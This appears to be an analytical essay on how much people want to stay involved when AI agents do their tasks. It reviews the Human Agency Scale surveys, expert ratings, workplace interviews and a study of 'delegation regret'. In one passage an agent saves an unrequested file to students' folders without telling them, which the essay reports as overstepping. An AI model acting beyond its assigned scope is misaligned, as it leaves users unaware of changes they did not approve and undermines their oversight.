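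The survey doesn't show how common that wish is. People explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say in only 8.8% of answers, and those who asked for both help and execution didn't necessarily ask for any of these. But the question didn't mention approval, so more people may have wanted it than wrote it down. Requests also varied widely by task. People asked for help or advice in about 92% of answers about emotional distress, while they asked the AI to do the job itself in 77% of those about scheduling appointments.

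### Whether "needed" means "wanted"

Shao and colleagues had workers place each task on the Human Agency Scale by asking, "how much of your collaboration would be needed to complete this task effectively?" Wheeler and colleagues asked how much collaboration "would be needed for successful completion". Both questions are about *g*, but Shao and colleagues report the answers as the level of involvement workers desire, and Wheeler and colleagues discuss theirs as desired collaboration.

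Other researchers interpret the "needed" question the same way. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked it of 202 workers in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* and describe it as a measure of desired collaboration. *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the scale to 12 study tasks, such as summarising an article, and also describes it as measuring the involvement people prefer.

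A graphic designer who loves drawing layouts but believes an AI could produce them alone should answer H1. A clerk who hates reconciling accounts but thinks an AI would fail without help should answer H4. A researcher who reads these answers as preferences would conclude that the designer wants no part in the work and the clerk wants a large one, when the reverse is true.

The rest of the questionnaire also led workers to think about how much human involvement the task needed, rather than how much they wanted. Just before the question, they rated how much physical effort, uncertainty, expertise and empathy the task involved. Those who chose H3 or above could then select reasons, nearly all of which described the task, such as specialist knowledge or the need for checking. One reason, which referred to high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control", combined a fact about the task with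 a wish. The list had no option for workers who simply liked doing the work.

Workers and experts rated the tasks on the same scale, so the figure of 47.5% mainly shows that they disagreed about what the tasks require, not that workers want more involvement than their tasks require. The question is easy to misread, so some workers probably answered with what they wanted, but there is no way to tell from the survey how many did. Job fears could also have affected the answers, since workers who suspect that employers will read the results have a reason to say that the work needs them. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have held back their honest views for fear of surveillance or of losing their jobs.

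Wheeler and colleagues found no link between people's collaboration ratings and how much automation they wanted, after adjusting for the other factors. If the ratings measured a wish to take part, people who gave high ratings should have wanted less automation, so the result suggests that people took the collaboration question literally. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that collaboration and automation aren't opposite ends of one scale. A simpler explanation is that the collaboration question asked what the task needs, while the automation question asked what the person wants.

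The separate question about automation is better evidence of what people want, because respondents were told to assume that the AI can do the whole task. This removes much of *g* but not all of it, since the AI might still do the task badly. That is presumably one reason why trust predicted the answers so strongly. Even people who assume an equally good result have to weigh *v* against *c*, the burden of their involvement. Someone who enjoys cooking but gets home at eight may want an AI to plan dinner. Their answer shows that *c* is larger than *v* on a weekday, even though they still value planning meals.

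Companies that ask only whether a task needs a person could automate work that people value. Ranjit and colleagues found that tasks more exposed to AI, judging by patents, scored slightly higher for happiness and for freedom in how to do the work. A language model imitating workers rated most of the tasks, but people's ratings of 171 tasks showed the same pattern on these two points.

### A question that holds the result fixed

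A survey could measure *v* more directly by fixing everything else. It might ask:

*Suppose an AI agent would do this task exactly as well without you as with you, and your job and pay would not change. Which parts, if any, would you still want to do, decide or understand yourself? What is the most time you would spend on them?*

The first sentence sets *g* to zero and removes the fear of losing one's job. The list in the second sentence separates taking part in the work from having a say and from understanding what happens. The last part measures how much people want to be involved by the most time they would spend. If the result is the same either way, involvement is worth keeping only if *v* exceeds *c*, so this maximum time measures *v*. A traveller who values their time at $24 an hour and would spend up to half an hour choosing restaurants puts a value of $12 on making the choice.

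Researchers could ask a random half of respondents this version of the question and ask the other half the same question without the first sentence. Suppose 60% of people want to approve a hotel booking when the question doesn't mention quality or jobs, and 25% still want to when it holds both constant. Worry about quality or jobs would then account for 35 of the 60 percentage points.

Some people won't accept the assumption that an agent would do as well, however clearly the question states it. A follow-up could ask how likely they think that is, and researchers could check whether the doubters answered differently. Respondents would still have no money at stake, unlike participants in the experiments who gave up real earnings to keep a decision. Wheeler and colleagues asked what people would pay for a one-time AI service. The median was $10, but one answer was $200,000. Travel, which ranked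 first for automation preference, had one of the lowest medians, at $5. People may be glad to let an agent do a task without thinking it saves them much.

### How ratings of need go out of date

The experts, judging what AI could do in early 2025, placed only aerospace engineers and mathematicians mainly at H5. Two of the mathematicians in the survey also saw little use for AI, and one called it "useless at this moment". A third, who was translating number theory into the proof-checking language Lean, imagined that a much stronger AI might fill gaps in proofs and do the translation by itself.

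About 18 months after the survey ended, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, so H5 no longer describes AI's ability to prove theorems.

But proving theorems is only part of a mathematician's job. The mathematicians surveyed also read papers, learned techniques, went to seminars to find collaborators and looked for problems worth working on. People still had to confirm that the Riemann proof proved the right statement, and many mathematicians see understanding as the main aim of their work. A new rating would have to consider each task separately. Proving a stated theorem might now be at H2 or even H1. Choosing which questions to study might stay higher, but partly because mathematicians want to make that choice themselves, and a scale of how much people are needed isn't meant to measure what they want.

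Experts can also expect too much of AI. In 2025 they put computer programmers mainly at H1, yet a year later people using Anthropic's coding agent still made most of the decisions about what to do. The comparison is loose, because the occupation "computer programmer" is narrower than everything people do with a coding agent. Even so, it is a reason to check when experts gave their ratings and which systems they had in mind before using those ratings to decide which jobs need people. Shao and colleagues describe their results as a picture of early 2025 and say that later surveys should track the changes.

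Preferences can also change for reasons other than improvements in AI. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had used AI for a task wanted more automation of it. Using AI may have reassured them, or people who already wanted to hand over the task may have been the first to try it. In the earlier survey, daily use of language models at work made no significant difference to how much automation workers wanted. Those with more than ten years in their occupation wanted slightly more than those with one or two years, perhaps because they were tired of the routine parts or felt more secure in their jobs. To find out whether experience changes what people want, researchers would have to ask the same people before and after working with an agent for some time.

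### Workers who didn't choose the AI

People who already work with AI often want more specific things than a rating of "collaboration" can capture. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 people in healthcare, finance and management about the systems at their workplaces. Many of these systems, such as shift-scheduling software, were narrower than today's general-purpose agents.

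The doctors received suggestions from the software and made the final decisions. One radiologist wanted a warning when the software was given a type of scan it handled badly. Bank staff had less say, because the software approved or refused loans and they had to tell the customer the result. They wanted to know why it had refused an application and what the customer could change. Some also wanted to correct decisions that ignored special circumstances, such as a bankruptcy that followed a natural disaster.

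In the management group, everyone was expected to follow the software's output. One restaurant worker wondered why the system always put the same colleague at the bar and wanted to know how it assigned stations. The worker also missed talking to managers and colleagues, which happened much less after the system took over.

Lee and colleagues conclude that what workers need depends on who makes the decision and who has to answer for it. The bank staff had to answer for decisions they hadn't made, like the operators who take the blame in Elish's account of moral crumple zones. The staff's wish to correct a refusal is mostly about *g*, since they thought the software got some cases wrong. They needed to understand its reasons because a customer was sitting in front of them. Missing one's colleagues belongs to *v*, because it has nothing to do with the quality of the schedule.

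The study can't fully separate the effect of a worker's role from that of their field, because all the doctors had the final say and all the bankers had to explain the software's decisions. Bankers might want explanations for customers even if they made the decisions themselves. But unlike surveys about hypothetical agents, the interviews show that an employer may have decided how much the AI does before anyone asks the workers, who then want ways to question or repair its decisions.

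### Errors or overstepped permission

People may regret letting an agent do something because they dislike what it did or because it acted without involving them. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) argue in *Assistant or Actor?* that the second kind of regret is common. They had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent, to find a payment deadline, write and send an email to a professor, compare internship offers, plan a schedule and check whether an assignment was ready to submit. The students rated each task from 1 to 5 on several questions.

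Trust in the agent was lowest for the email task, at 3.1, compared with 3.8 or more for the other tasks. The wish for the agent to ask before acting was highest, at 4.65, compared with 2.85 or less. All 20 students named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part, although most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret" and say that it came from the agent exceeding its authority rather than from mistakes.

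The evidence for that cause is weak. The task told students to have the agent draft and send the email, so the agent did what they had asked. One student admitted having told it to send the message but still thought it should have waited for a review, because they might have added or removed something. That concern is about the result, even if it looks like one about permission. The email also had the lowest success rating, 3.7, while the other tasks scored between 4.3 and 4.8, so some of the discomfort may have come from the text.

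How the study measured regret adds to the doubt. After each task, the students described its most confusing or risky aspect, which invites complaints even from satisfied students. They all did the tasks in the same order, and the email was the only task in which the agent contacted another person.

The schedule task is a better example of an agent overstepping. The students had asked for a plan, and OpenClaw also saved a file in their folder. Eight of the 20 students were surprised, and one complained that the agent hadn't mentioned the file. A bad result is a less likely explanation for their surprise here, because the schedule was useful and the file did little harm. But the surprised students didn't necessarily regret delegating the task, and trust in the agent for this task was still 3.85.

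An experiment could separate the two causes by varying them independently. Some students would approve a preview of the email before it went out and others would not be asked to, and half of the emails in each group would contain the same small mistake. If students regretted a flawless email more when they hadn't approved it, the missing permission would matter in itself. If only the mistake affected their regret, they would have wanted the preview to catch errors.

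Either result would be a reason to show people an email before sending it, and 15 of the 20 students asked for better previews. The difference between the results would matter more once agents rarely made mistakes. Students who wanted the preview only to catch errors could then do without it, while those who wanted to give permission would still want the agent to ask. People who ask for a preview may still not read it carefully; Anthropic found that most of its testers approved a dangerous command.
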